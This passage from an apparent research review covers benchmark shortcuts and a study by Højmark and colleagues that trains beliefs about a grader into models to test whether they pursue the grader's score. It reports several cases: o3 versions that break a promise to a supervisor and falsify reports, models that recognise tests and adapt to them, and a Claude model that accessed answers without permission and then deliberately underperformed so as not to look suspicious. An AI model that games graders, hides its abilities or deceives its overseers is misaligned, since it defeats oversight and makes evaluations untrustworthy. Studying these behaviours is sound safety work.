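The unmodified agent lost 67 points, but this may overstate how much it depended on the cues, because the balanced version is also harder for an agent that ignores them. The agent can search or list files at most four times and open them at most six times, and each opening shows half of a file. In the balanced version, one of the two evidence documents always has its key entries in the second half, so reading both takes at least three openings. In the original version, two openings are enough for three quarters of the questions.

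File names and folders also affect how much agents must search. *System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses* (2026) reports that agents needed 3 to 6 search turns on average when files had descriptive names and sat in one folder, but 7 to 16 when names were random and folders were deeply nested. An agent with a fixed search allowance could run out before it found the evidence. Raising the allowance in both versions of Syn-Ledger would show how much of the 67 points is due to agents running out.

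Comparing each revised harness with the unmodified one is more informative, since both face the same limits. HarnessEvolve's lead over the unmodified harness fell from 11.7 points in the original version to 3.0 in the balanced one, a drop of 8.7 points (95% interval: 2.4 to 14.9). CHASE's lead grew from 5.3 points to 23.1, so the balanced version left room for improvement.

CHASE also aims to find shortcuts that nobody has listed. After each revision of the harness, a second AI agent looks for a change in the benchmark's presentation that removes the revision's advantage without altering the questions or answers. If the effect recurs on new questions, later revisions must keep their advantage under that change too. The effect does not always recur. On a benchmark of questions about company accounts, one harmless-looking tag in the search results seemed to remove 4.4 points of the advantage,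 but on new questions the advantage rose by 1.6 points. A slightly different tag removed 12.2 points at first and 9.8 on new questions.

The evidence from real programming tasks is more limited. On part of SWE-Bench Pro, HarnessEvolve's advantage fell from 8.6 to 3.8 percentage points when Zhu and colleagues changed the formatting of the problem reports and the order of fields in the tools' output. With 21 tasks run five times each, that is a drop from nine extra successes to four.

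### Learned goals

Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour, can teach the wrong goal, just as ordinary training can teach the wrong feature. In 2022, Langosco and colleagues showed this with CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs through a level to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, so heading for the coin and heading for the end earned the same reward. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the end. It could still get through the level, so it had kept its skill but was using it for the wrong goal.

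For a language model, the counterpart of the end of the level may be its *grader*, the automated process that scores its work during training. A model that wants to help users and a model that wants a high score behave identically whenever the grader rewards what users want. Testers can't move the grader as easily as a coin, so Højmark and colleagues changed what the model believes about it:

1. They choose a matter of programming style with no right answer, such as single or double quotation marks.
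2. They generate thousands of documents, including memos and news articles, in which the grader prefers single quotes and users prefer double quotes. One copy of the model trains on these.
3. A second copy trains on documents with the two preferences swapped.
4. Both copies do the same programming tasks, none of which mentions the preferences.

If *R* is the share of answers with single quotes, the result is

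gap = *R*(grader prefers single, users double) − *R*(grader prefers double, users single).

A positive gap means the model sides with the grader. This is a counterfactual pair, except that its members are copies of a model with different beliefs. Højmark and colleagues mostly report the difference in log-odds, because a percentage near 0 or 100 has little room to move.

The documents need to give both preferences. In early trials that gave only one, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law required a certain coding style, inferred that the leadership would want to obey the law, and adopted the style. Someone who saw only its code would have concluded that it cared about European law.

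To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of an open model, gpt-oss-120b, to please the grader, the users or the leadership. The method identified the right target on nearly every comparison for the versions trained to please the grader or the leadership. But the version trained to please users slightly favoured the grader on three of the four sets of tasks. The team attributes this to weak training of that version and notes that the original model already leaned towards the grader. This explanation is plausible but was made after the fact. The absolute size of a gap deserves some caution, and comparisons between stages of one model's training are safer.

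The team made such a comparison with versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during one long run of reinforcement learning that included no safety training. In one test, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and then can't finish the task without it. This time, in the documents, the grader and OpenAI's leadership disagree about whether honesty or finishing the task matters more. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

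| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The gap grew from about 0.7 to 4.2 in log-odds. A second test, in which the model could falsify a report, gave a similar result. On matters of style, the gap also tended to grow during training whenever the grader was one of the two parties, but it changed relatively little in other conflicts, such as those between users and the leadership. The later versions are therefore unlikely to have just paid more attention to all the documents.

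Training a model to exploit its tests had a similar effect. The average gap in favour of the grader rose from 33 to 86 points in gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5.

The method has weak points. The documents about honesty describe situations much like the test, and on some tasks the models seldom recalled the documents' content. Højmark and colleagues matched the length and variety of the documents for each side, but they can't rule out that some other difference made one side more persuasive.

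### Models that recognise a test

Unlike an image classifier, a language model may recognize that it is being tested and adjust its behavior. This adds to the ways of gaming a known test that VQA-CP revealed. Højmark and colleagues give examples of models that noticed the conflict between grader and users. One followed the users because it expected graders to reward that choice. Another treated the grader's stated preference as a trap and sided with the leadership. GPT-5.5 also concluded that the contrast was a test and wrote its code in the users' style.

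In the first of these examples, the model passed the test for the very reason the test was meant to detect. The examples show that siding with users is weak evidence of loyalty to users when the model can see the conflict. The team picked the examples by hand, so they do not show how often the model passes for this reason.

This is one reason to train the beliefs into the model instead of writing them in the prompt. The team searched the models' output for signs of doubt about the implanted beliefs and found no clear case. But written reasoning is an incomplete record. Højmark and colleagues cite a report by the AI company Anthropic on its model Claude Opus 4.8, in which a monitor of the model's activations detected signs that the model was aware of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model mentioned grading.

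Suspicion that is equally common in both copies of a model can't easily explain a 78-point gap between them, because it should push both scores in the same direction. It could explain the gap if the documents made one copy more suspicious than the other. With only one score from one model, there is no second copy to help rule out suspicion as the cause.

In one piece of its reasoning, the late o3 recalled that the leadership treats lying as a serious failure and considered whether it was being tested for honesty. It concluded that it was not, because an honest refusal would fail the unit tests, and then made the promise and broke it. If it had concluded that it was being tested for honesty, it might well have kept the promise, and a tester who saw only the result would have recorded the model as honest.

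Expecting an inspection can also make a model do worse. Højmark and colleagues cite another Anthropic report, in which a Claude Mythos model accessed the correct answers without permission, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".
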